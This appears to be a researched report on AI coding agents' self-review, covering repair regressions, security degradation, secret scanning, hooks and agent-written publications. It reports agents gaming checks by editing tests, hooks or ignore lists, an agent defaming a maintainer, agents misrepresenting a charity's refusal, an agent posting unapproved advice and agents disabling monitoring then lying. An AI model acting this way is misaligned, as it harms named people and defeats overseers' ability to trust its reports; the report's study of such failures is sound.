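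In one task, the reviewer found a memory leak, a typo and some unused code in a patch that passed 16 of 17 tests. Given the summary, Sonnet fixed all three problems by changing four lines, and the patch still passed 16 tests. Given the full comment, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the result passed only 8 tests. According to Imbue, the longer analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. This is consistent with the earlier finding that agents repair more faults when they know which tests fail, because the name of a failing test is evidence of the fault, while a long discussion of possible causes may lead the agent to redesign the code.

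A small change to the fixer's instructions also helped Sonnet. The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. Softer versions told it to act only when confident, or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. The exact wording made little difference. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its most severe regressions (where something that worked before stops working), but Opus was largely unaffected.

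This is probably because the original prompt required an edit for every finding, even a doubtful or difficult one. Permission to skip a finding gives the agent an acceptable alternative. It doesn't make the agent's judgement more accurate, though, and a skipped fault stays in the code until someone else deals with it.

### When another review costs more than it gains

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many solutions models repaired and how many they damaged when reviewing drafts for 116 programming problems. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a new prompt and returned a final program, but could not run any code.

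| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5 considerably but made no net difference for Opus, which had fewer faults to fix. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and found that helpful reviews tended to repair a detail, while harmful ones replaced a working solution. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method based on a sorted list with one that failed. They didn't count how often this happened. The prompt always required a complete program, which may have encouraged rewriting.

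These counts make it possible to estimate when a review stops being worthwhile. Let b be the share of work that is correct before the review, r the share of faulty work that the review and repair fix, and k the share of correct work that they break. Then:

change in the share of correct work = (1 − b) × r − b × k

The change is zero when b = r / (r + k). For GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts, r is 21/33 and k is 6/83, so the review would do more harm than good if more than about 90% of the drafts were correct.

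The formula also shows why a second round usually gains less than the first. GPT-5.5's self-review raised the share of correct programs from 72% to 84%. At the same rates, another round would add only about 4 points. But the remaining faults are probably harder to find, because the first review missed them or failed to fix them. If the second round fixed half as large a share of the faults, the share of correct programs would fall by about 1 point.

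### Security after repeated refinement

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, reported that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of AI refinement. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that analysis tools and experts had checked for vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, with no human intervention between rounds, producing 400 versions.

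The researchers counted 158 vulnerabilities with prompts for new features, 124 with prompts for better performance, 67 with prompts for simply "better" code and 38 with prompts for better security. In one case, a performance prompt led the model to remove a memory bounds check in the first round.

The 37.6% figure appears only in the paper's abstract, which doesn't give the starting count. It can't be an increase over the original code, which had no known vulnerabilities. In the main text, the average is 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

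Most of these prompts weren't requests for review, and adding a feature gives a model more code to get wrong. The security prompts, such as "Identify and fix any potential security issues in this code," come closest to a self-review. About 27% of those rounds improved security on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. In later rounds, new and subtler faults often outweighed the gains. For example, the model sometimes replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own.

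*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 chains of revisions had more vulnerabilities than at the start. The reported rate for chains with security prompts was 28.6%, although this doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 24 chains in that group. For newer models, the paper counts only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, which increased in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because this count is narrower, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

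Agyekum and Santos (2026) tested something closer to a real repair loop in *Does Fixing Break Security?*. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services, and checking tools sent back specific errors for up to five rounds. Of 5,968 runs, 13.8% had at least one security check that passed in one round and failed in the next. Many of these cases were ambiguous because the same check applied to several resources and still passed for some of them. Excluding the ambiguous cases, the rate was 3.3%.

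The repairs helped overall, raising the average share of security checks passed from 73.2% at the start to 83.1% after three rounds. Rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other rounds, so large edits are a warning sign here too. These studies support the claim that repeated refinement can introduce security faults, but the 37.6% figure is a poor estimate for an agent that repairs specific findings.

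### When to stop

Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds without human review. Agyekum and Santos found little improvement after the third round, but their pass rates for rounds 3 to 5 differ by less than a point and come from different sets of files, because files that passed every check left the loop. Three rounds is a reasonable limit, but the evidence doesn't show that it is better than other limits. New evidence, such as a test that still fails, is a better reason to run another round than a fixed count.

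An agent may keep editing whether or not the work needs it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models to refactor 60 small, clean Java projects ten times each, without saying what to improve. Most of the gain in code quality came in the first round, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. Some removed code they had added earlier. On the larger projects, Claude Opus 4.8 still edited the code in 72% of the rounds in which it appeared to say that no change was needed. Those statements were identified by a keyword search, which made some errors, and the repeated requests put unusual pressure on the agents. But an instruction to "review again until there is nothing left to improve" creates similar pressure, so the harness should limit the number of rounds.

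After each repair, the harness should rerun every test, not just the one for the reported fault, and compare the results with those from before the repair. In the qutebrowser example, this would have shown that Sonnet's edit broke the test. Even when the fault is real, a repair can break something else, as Cuadron and Gupta found when they told agents that verification had failed.

The harness also needs to save the work before each repair. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failed runs in which agents had edited the right functions. In 97, the agent wrote code close to the reference solution and then overwrote or corrupted it. Five of these versions were identical to the reference, and all five passed the tests when the researchers restored them. The researchers recognised the right versions by comparing them with the reference, but a harness has no reference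 and must choose between versions using weaker evidence.

Jin and Chen propose running the original and the repaired code on the same tests. Applied to an agent's repairs, their method suggests these rules:

| Original code | Repaired code | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Keep the original, since the repair was probably unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Restore the original |
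| Fails | Passes | Keep the repair |
| Fails | Fails | Try again within the limit, then ask a person |

In their experiment, the models rejected 55% of correct solutions on average on one set of tasks, and this kind of comparison reduced that to 16%. The comparison relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which an agent usually doesn't have.

The first rule is unsafe when the tests can't detect the reported fault. If the agent removes the access token from the log line in the earlier example, both versions may pass every test with the same outputs, and the harness would restore the original, which logs the token. So the agent should first write a test that fails on the original because the token appears in the log.

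If the agent can neither demonstrate a fault nor rule it out, it should pass the finding to a person, along with the evidence and both versions of the code. It should do the same when a repair would require a much larger change than the finding seems to justify. The CodeRabbit results suggest that sending every comment would waste much of that person's time, so what happens in the meantime should depend on the possible harm. A possible leak should hold up the release until someone has looked at it, but a suggestion about a variable name can wait or go unanswered.

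## Whether self-review keeps secrets and security flaws out of commits

Public data show how often secrets and security flaws get through, but usually not which checks ran beforehand.

### How common leaks and vulnerabilities are

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counts the passwords, keys and tokens in public GitHub commits each year. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives a total of 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The leak rate was 3.2% for commits that named Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

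GitGuardian describes these rates as shares of commits, but the 1.5% may be the number of secrets per 100 commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%. The 3.2% is slightly higher than the rate in Claude Code's worst month, August, when GitGuardian counted 31 secrets per 1,000 commits. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month, so the two figures must come from different counts.

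By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, so the number of secrets per line may have been similar.

GitGuardian didn't record whether an agent had reviewed its work or whether the developer had supplied the secret, so its figures can't show whether self-review works. In a different sample, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hardcoded credentials in 0.9% of pull requests by five coding agents, compared with 2.2% of those by people. The results may differ because pull requests usually go to projects with some checks, while many public commits belong to personal projects.

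*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 450 tasks built from 150 real cases of vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent must write the part of a program that once contained the vulnerability, using a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether an attack succeeds. Six leading agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 16% to 25%. Ordinary commits are probably much safer, because these tasks come from places where people had already made a security mistake.

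The agents could test their code, but nobody asked them to review its security. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java class that imports archives of YAML data files. It wrote 33 of its own checks, fixed a problem with corrupt archives and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, having used the default YAML loader, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program creates.

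### What a security self-review removes and breaks

In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction similar to a self-review on two small open-weight models, using tasks for which the model had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. They told the model that its code would run in production under strict security requirements, and that it should reread its draft and fix any weaknesses before finishing. In another version, they also described the weakness the task tested for and how to avoid it.

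In other runs, the models received no such instruction, but Semgrep, a static analysis tool, checked their draft code. When one of its rules matched, the model received a warning with the faulty code and a suggested fix. The table combines both models' results on two benchmarks, calculated from the published percentages. Each row covers 765 runs.

| Condition | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Doesn't work |
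|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 75 | 649 | 41 |
| Reread the draft and fix weaknesses | 462 | 187 | 116 |
| Reread, with the weakness described | 587 | 36 | 142 |
| Scanner warnings, standard rules | 195 | 461 | 109 |
| Scanner warnings, rules written for these tasks | 645 | 10 | 110 |

The instruction to reread cut insecure results by 71%, but left 187 of them and nearly tripled the number of programs that didn't work. Because it combined a security reminder with a request for review, some of the gain may have come from safer first drafts. The first row also seems to include the runs Han and colleagues used to select the tasks, which would slightly exaggerate the improvement.

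Han and colleagues then examined the 187 insecure results. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning but delivered insecure code anyway. Sometimes it decided the fix was outside the request or another part of the system was responsible. Sometimes it fixed only part of the problem, for example by blocking private network addresses but still following redirects, which can lead to the same addresses. In the other 28%, the model reviewed unrelated risks and missed the vulnerability. A checklist that asks only whether the agent has considered security would therefore let many of these results through. A better checklist would ask for an input that might exploit the code and the result of trying it.

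Newer models also recognise many of their own vulnerabilities when asked. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects where similar code elsewhere was insecure. When an agent wrote the same kind of flaw, the researchers asked it in the same conversation whether its code contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 76% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%. Without that question, Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 12% of its final messages, and the other two never did. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models flagged 70 of 89 programs (79%) that they had written and that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable.

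These results are better than the near-chance verdicts in BOBA-Bench, but both studies tested the models only on vulnerable code, so they don't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure code. They also measured only detection, not whether the agent would then repair the flaw without breaking anything.

Sun and colleagues' results also show a risk in one common checklist item. gptme's list includes checking whether the code follows the project's existing patterns, which is bad advice if those patterns are insecure. Without extra instructions, the share of secure results was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general security reminder, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. The agents received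 these instructions before they wrote the code, but an agent that edits its code to match the project during self-review could copy a flaw in the same way.

### General reminders and named flaws

A general reminder can help a capable model a lot. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to their tasks asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of code that worked and was secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of four models, reaching 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with almost no loss of working code. The fourth, DeepSeek V4-Pro, gained only 1 point. Even with the reminder, the agents rarely prevented the exposure of private information or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address it shouldn't contact.

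A long list of named flaws helped an older model less. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a list of weakness types and asked it to choose the relevant ones before it wrote each of 186 features. It chose about seven per feature, but even for the features it then wrote securely, it chose only about two thirds of the relevant types. With the list, the number of secure, working features rose from 22 to 27, but the number of working features in total fell from 106 to 93. When the researchers named the right type, the model wrote 28 secure features and 103 working ones.

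Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, compared general and specific guidance directly. They ran three coding agents on the same model and measured how often the agents wrote working code with a particular vulnerability:

| Guidance before writing | Runs with the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 secure coding principles from OWASP, a security foundation | 24.2% |
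| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the exact task | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows show an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. Guidance for the exact task requires knowing the vulnerability in advance, so a principle for a class of code is more practical for a checklist.

An example from Han and colleagues shows what such a principle could add. A model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. It wrote in its reasoning that the characters `#` and `?` would make the prefix invalid, but its code checked only for slashes and empty text. It then reread the code and concluded the check was sufficient. An attacker could enter `evil.com#` and send the request to another site, because everything after the `#` is not part of the domain. "Validate user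 input" is too general to expose this mistake. A more useful item would be "If user input becomes part of a web address, reject every character that can end the domain name, and test each one."

Agents don't reliably learn such lessons from their own repairs. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents that saw a failing security test fixed the vulnerability 86% of the time. In a new session, they wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, about as often as agents that had never fixed it. When asked to write a note for later sessions, they often described only the task they had just fixed. Guo and colleagues therefore built a system that turns an agent's failures into principles for a class of code and keeps a revision only if it helps in new runs. The system lowered the recurrence rate to 11.5%.

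A developer can do the same by hand, adding a checklist item after each confirmed vulnerability and testing the item on similar tasks. This is likely to be safer than asking for one security review after another, because repeated refinement can introduce vulnerabilities.

### How a hook blocks a commit

None of these experiments measured how often self-review keeps a real password out of a commit. For passwords and keys in a recognisable format, a hook offers a more dependable check because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. With a Git hook, the process is:

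1. The agent selects the changes for the commit, which Git calls staging them, and runs `git commit`.
2. Before recording anything, Git runs the hook. The hook starts a secret scanner, static analysis and the tests.
3. Each tool returns an exit code. If any of them signals a failure, the hook fails and Git refuses the commit.
4. The agent reads the error message, corrects the work and tries again.

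The main loophole is Git's `--no-verify` option, which skips this hook.

A hook in the harness can close that loophole. It can inspect a tool call before it runs and block it, and the model then receives the hook's message instead of the command's result (*YUL*, 2026). A developer could use such a hook to reject any commit command that contains `--no-verify`.

Richardson's *GenAI-based development platform* repeats the checks at several stages. The Git hook runs the tests and gitleaks, a secret scanner. GitHub runs tests and scans again after each push, so these checks still happen if the agent has skipped the hook. Checks on the pull request can then prevent a merge. In a public repository, a scan after the push is too late to keep a secret private, but GitHub's push protection rejects pushes that contain recognised credentials. Preventing the leak matters because owners often fail to replace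 leaked secrets. GitGuardian found that over 64% of the working secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

Coding products also include security checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the command `/security-review` examines the differences between the current branch and the default branch on the server. A model does the review, and the developer has to start it. GitHub's coding agent runs its review and scans automatically before it opens a pull request, but its dependency scan can find only known vulnerabilities in a project's libraries, not new ones in the agent's code.

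The handbook warns that a hook can also publish secrets or unfinished work if it commits and pushes everything at the end of a session. It recommends leaving the push to a person.

### What scanners miss

Secret scanners work best on keys with a fixed format. GitGuardian could link 55% of the secrets it found in 2025 to a specific service. The rest were passwords, private keys and other credentials without a standard format, which are harder to distinguish from harmless text. Scanners take time to recognise keys from new services such as DeepSeek, for which GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys in 2025. Scanners also miss leaks like the access token in the earlier logging example.

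Static analysis has larger gaps. Han and colleagues ran Semgrep's standard rules on 888 working programs, 324 of them insecure. The rules caught about 119 of the insecure programs (37%) but also flagged about 80 secure ones, which made up 40% of all the programs flagged. In *Broken by Default*, the analysis tool CodeQL caught none of 90 programs with proven vulnerabilities.

This explains why, in the table of 765 runs, the scanner with standard rules did so much worse than the instruction to reread. Of the 461 insecure results the scanner left, 392 never triggered a warning. The rules in the last row did far better because an AI agent had written them from the same models' answers to the same tasks. When Han and colleagues derived rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs in that half and only 7% of those in the other half. The last row therefore shows how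 well models can respond to accurate warnings, not what a developer can expect from an ordinary scanner.

The search patterns in Nous Research's instructions for Hermes show why a scanner misses so much. They flag `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in a data file, but not the YAML loader that let Kimi K3's program create arbitrary Java classes. They also flag a database query that inserts user data inside the `execute` call, but not one the program builds on the line above.

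Some flaws have no pattern, such as code that lets one customer see another's invoice. Whether that is allowed depends on a policy that may not appear anywhere in the code. In the main runs by Wu and colleagues, which had no security reminder, the six agents together secured 34% of the memory-safety tasks but only 2% of those on server-side request forgery and 1% of those on information exposure. A self-review could help with such flaws if the checklist includes the policy, for example that only an invoice's owner and the accounts team may open it.

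A scanner must also examine exactly what Git will commit. The Hermes instructions tell the agent to search the staged changes, but in the last step it runs `git add -A` and commits immediately. That command stages every other changed or new file that Git isn't set to ignore, so a new settings file with a password could enter a commit labelled "[verified]" without being scanned. Running the scanner from a Git hook avoids this problem because the hook runs after staging. An agent that reviews its work with plain `git diff` can miss the same file, since that command doesn't show the contents of new files or changes already staged.

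### Checks that an agent can edit

An agent can get past a hook by changing what the hook checks. It could delete a failing test, change the expected result, add a file to the scanner's ignore list or edit the hook itself. The commit would then pass a weaker check. Wu and colleagues found that when Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes left the problem unfixed, reasoning that "the test is too strict". An agent that reasons this way might also edit the test.

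For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug and confirm that the test fails for the expected reason. Once that test is committed, a hook blocks edits to test files while the agent works on the fix. Without a hook, the reviewer can reject any change that touches a test. The restriction applies only to fixes, because adding a feature usually requires new tests. If an existing test is wrong, the agent has to report it to someone who can change it.

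Like the tests, the scanner's settings, its ignore list, the hook scripts and the files that control the server's checks should be protected from the agent. Ideally, the agent's account has no permission to change any of them, since a hook that the agent can rewrite offers little protection. Richardson plans to block his agent from editing the files that control the server's checks.

It isn't clear how often agents weaken such checks in practice. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 agent edits to files that automate testing and release. The paper's laboratory experiments had induced agents to weaken checks, but none of these edits removed a signature check, which confirms that software comes from the expected source. Only 23 of the edits involved files that mentioned a signature check, so this is weak evidence that agents leave checks alone.

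### How layers combine

Two imperfect checks can catch more than either one alone, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same faults:

share that escapes both = share that self-review misses × share of those that the scanner also misses

Suppose, purely for illustration, that self-review misses 40 of 100 faults and a scanner misses 20.

| | Scanner's misses among the 40 that self-review missed | Scanner's misses among the 60 that self-review caught | Faults that escape both |
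|---|---|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| The scanner misses half of what self-review missed | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the second row, the self-review adds nothing, because the scanner alone would also have let 20 faults through.

Different models miss some of the same vulnerabilities. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three quarters of them. If their misses were independent, the four together would have missed about one vulnerability (0.25⁴ × 265), but even all eight together missed 23. In 68% of the individual misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but given a different cause, so a repair based on its report could easily leave the vulnerability in place.

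A scanner works differently from a model, but it is useful as a second check only if it catches flaws that the model misses. In *Broken by Default*, CodeQL caught none of the 19 programs that the models failed to flag. To see whether a second check is worthwhile, a developer can run both on the project's past vulnerabilities and count how many escape both. If many do, a test that attacks the running program may help more than another reading of the code.

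Extra checks, like extra checklist items, also add false alarms. A recognised key should always block a commit, but it may be better to send a less reliable warning to the agent or a person to investigate.

A person is often the last check, but only on the changes they read. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that between 43% and 56% of agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the systems it runs on were merged without human inspection. In the illustration with independent misses, 8 faults remain after self-review and the scanner. If a person reads only half of the changes and catches half of the faults in those, 6 of the 8 would still be released.

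## Whether self-review prevents harmful publications

To check whether an email is true or a blog post is fair, an agent has to look for evidence, often in material that the text doesn't mention, because no test suite can show either.

Suppose the agent in the session-length example has released its fix and drafts an email to all customers. It writes that a fault logged 212 of them out early, that a change by an employee, Dana Reed, caused the fault, and that the attached log shows the problem is gone.

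### Five questions about a text

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is every claim true? | A source for each claim, which the agent has opened and quoted | Whether the source is right |
| Did someone permit this publication? | The words of the request that authorise it | Whether a general request covers this case |
| Does it reveal anything private? | A list of the personal details and secrets in the text and attachments, with the origin of each | Details that identify someone only in combination |
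| Is it fair to the people it names? | The record of what they did and the reasons they gave | Tone and proportion |
| Will it reach only the right people? | The full list of recipients, taken from the mail system | Whether someone forwards it |

The agent can check the number 212 by rerunning its log query. Git can show who last edited the faulty line, but Dana Reed may only have reformatted the file, so the record doesn't justify blaming her. The attached log may contain other customers' names. The task was to make a repair, and its instructions never mentioned an email, so the agent can't quote anything that permits sending one.

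Whether sharing information violates privacy depends on who receives it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses contextual integrity, a theory in which a flow of information is appropriate if it suits the setting where someone first shared it. A medical appointment may belong in a message to the family but not in one to a manager. A checklist item that asks only whether the text contains sensitive information therefore can't settle whether it is safe to send.

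The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, proposed guidance for the open-source projects the foundation hosts, explains a European Union rule in force since 2 August 2026. Under this rule, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and a named person holds editorial responsibility. An agent's review of its own text wouldn't meet that condition. The draft recommends that agents write the text and leave posting to a person, because "Telling the human to review does not stop the agent posting."

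A model's own memory is the weakest check on facts. When a model lacks the information to check a claim, it may guess instead of reporting that the claim is unverified. Suppose one model guesses wrongly on 60% of such claims and another on only 5%, and both report the rest as unverified. Over 20 such claims, the first would give about 12 wrong answers and the second about one. Reviewing a draft may make wrong guesses more likely, since the draft already supplies an answer the model can confirm.

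Opening each cited source is more reliable and often simple. Scroll.in reports that the consultancy Deloitte had to correct fake citations in a 526-page health report for a Canadian province, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources invented by AI. Anyone who tried to open every reference would have found the ones that don't exist. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes careful reading.

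### Three cases

Nobody has rerun the following incidents with a better checklist, so any statement about which item could have stopped them is conjecture.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

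According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the project's policy required a person to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally when the commenters had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents, which keeps an agent's character and principles in a text file. Shambaugh later published the file. Its instructions were to not back down when right, to have strong opinions and to champion free speech. Its "Only Real Rule" was not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". A later copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes two instructions that are not in MJ Rathbun's file: to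 be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally.

The agent's anonymous operator said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post. When the agent told them about comments on its pull requests, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post. If the operator did direct the attack, a checklist question about permission would not have stopped it.

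Even if the agent acted alone, it could have answered yes to that question, because the operator had told it to blog frequently. Much depends on the wording of the rules, which differs between copies of OpenClaw's defaults. One copy tells the agent to ask before any public post. Another, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, lets it freely send messages and posts that the user requested, and a general instruction to blog might count as such a request.

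The question about fairness seems more promising. An agent that had to quote Shambaugh's stated reasons next to each accusation would at least have had to consider the beginners' task and the project's policy. But an agent instructed not to back down might still have considered the post fair. Requiring a person to approve any text that criticises a named person before release would be safer, because the rule needs less judgement. It would have delayed the post, provided the harness enforced the rule and the operator read the draft.

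Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the incident in an article that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. A script that searched his blog for each quotation would have found no match.

The AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which several agents pursue open-ended goals using their own computers and email accounts. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 when four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

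Some of the emails promoted a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim. One charity, Heifer International, answered two of the agents and turned both down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned from the reply that the charity had "read and reviewed" the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents presented the refusal as an endorsement, then claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Claude Opus 4.1 made this last claim even though its notes, which the harness included in every prompt, recorded the refusal.

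The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could, but nobody reviewed the emails before they went out. Asking Opus whether the claim was true might not have helped, because its notes contained both the refusal and the other agent's version. A checklist item requiring it to open Heifer's email and quote the sentence that supports the claim would have led it to the refusal. But Sonnet had read the refusal and misinterpreted it, so it could have quoted the email and still ticked the item. A separate reviewer who saw the claim beside the quotation would be more likely to object.

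In December 2025 the same project gave its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike was furious. This agent did have a checklist, which it called "Law M". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct how the agent applied it. The agent confirmed that it had clicked "Send", that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, and that the new email was at the top of the sent folder.

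Every item was true but concerned only delivery. None covered whether Pike would want the message or how the agent had obtained his address, which it had extracted from public commit data. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the AI Village as saying that the agents took the goal to mean sending hundreds of such emails. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and one organiser said they should probably have given that instruction when the agents first wrote to charities.

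In the third case, The Information reported in March 2026 that a Meta engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from the company's internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees could open systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had misused user data.

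The question about permission might have worked here, because the request was for an analysis and did not mention posting it. The question about truth might also have helped if the agent had to say whether it had tested its advice. Meta's spokesperson, however, told The Verge that the answer was labeled as automated and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had made other checks (reported in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, 2026).

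An agent that sees nothing wrong with an act has no reason to report it on a checklist. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of them then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

### Experiments with models that screen their own text

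Researchers first studied self-screening as a defence against people who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) found that models can recognise harmful content when they evaluate it themselves. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested this on inputs with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an attacker adds to get past a model's safeguards. The models still identified harmful inputs and outputs accurately, while dedicated filters such as Llama Guard failed. Attackers could also target the self-evaluation, but it remained the strongest defence the paper tested.

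That work mostly concerned text that is harmful no matter who reads it. An email that mentions someone's salary is harmful only if it goes to the wrong person, so the model must also understand the recipient and the task.

Goel and Gurevych tested this with 15 agents and 117 scenarios in simulated personal applications. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the shopping list also contains personal items. They counted a leak if the message contained anything the recipient shouldn't see, and counted the message as useful if it contained everything the recipient needed.

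On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios and wrote useful messages in 68.8%. Being better at the task didn't predict leaking less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. The leak rates are far higher than in ordinary use because an automated search had selected scenarios in which other models tended to leak.

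Goel and Gurevych then tried three light interventions. Each lowered the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points, counting only the scenarios in which the agent acted, and also made the messages more useful. One is apparently a short self-check before sending, with items on necessity, recipient, source and voice. If so, four well-chosen questions can prevent many leaks without blocking legitimate messages. They wouldn't make a careless agent safe, though, because an agent that leaked in 90% of the scenarios would still leak in more than half of them after a 36-point reduction.

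In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) compared two kinds of check on 149 email tasks. In both, DeepSeek V4-Flash wrote the emails after searching private messages and notes. In the first, the same model checked each draft in a separate call and sent rejected drafts back to the writer with its objections. The separate call should help, because models in the self-attribution study sometimes rated an email leak as harmless when it appeared to be their own act, but not otherwise.

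In the second design, a small Gemma model on the user's machine rewrote each draft before the check. It followed a list, made for that email, of what to keep, what to make less specific and what not to add. The researchers also tested requests that pressed the agent for exact values, raw records or other evidence. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Check by the same model | Rewrite, then check |
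|---|---|---|
| Emails that leaked, ordinary requests | 17 of 149 | 6 of 149 |
| Emails that leaked, pressing requests | 42 of 149 | 28 of 149 |
| Usable emails, ordinary requests | 127 of 149 | 138 of 149 |

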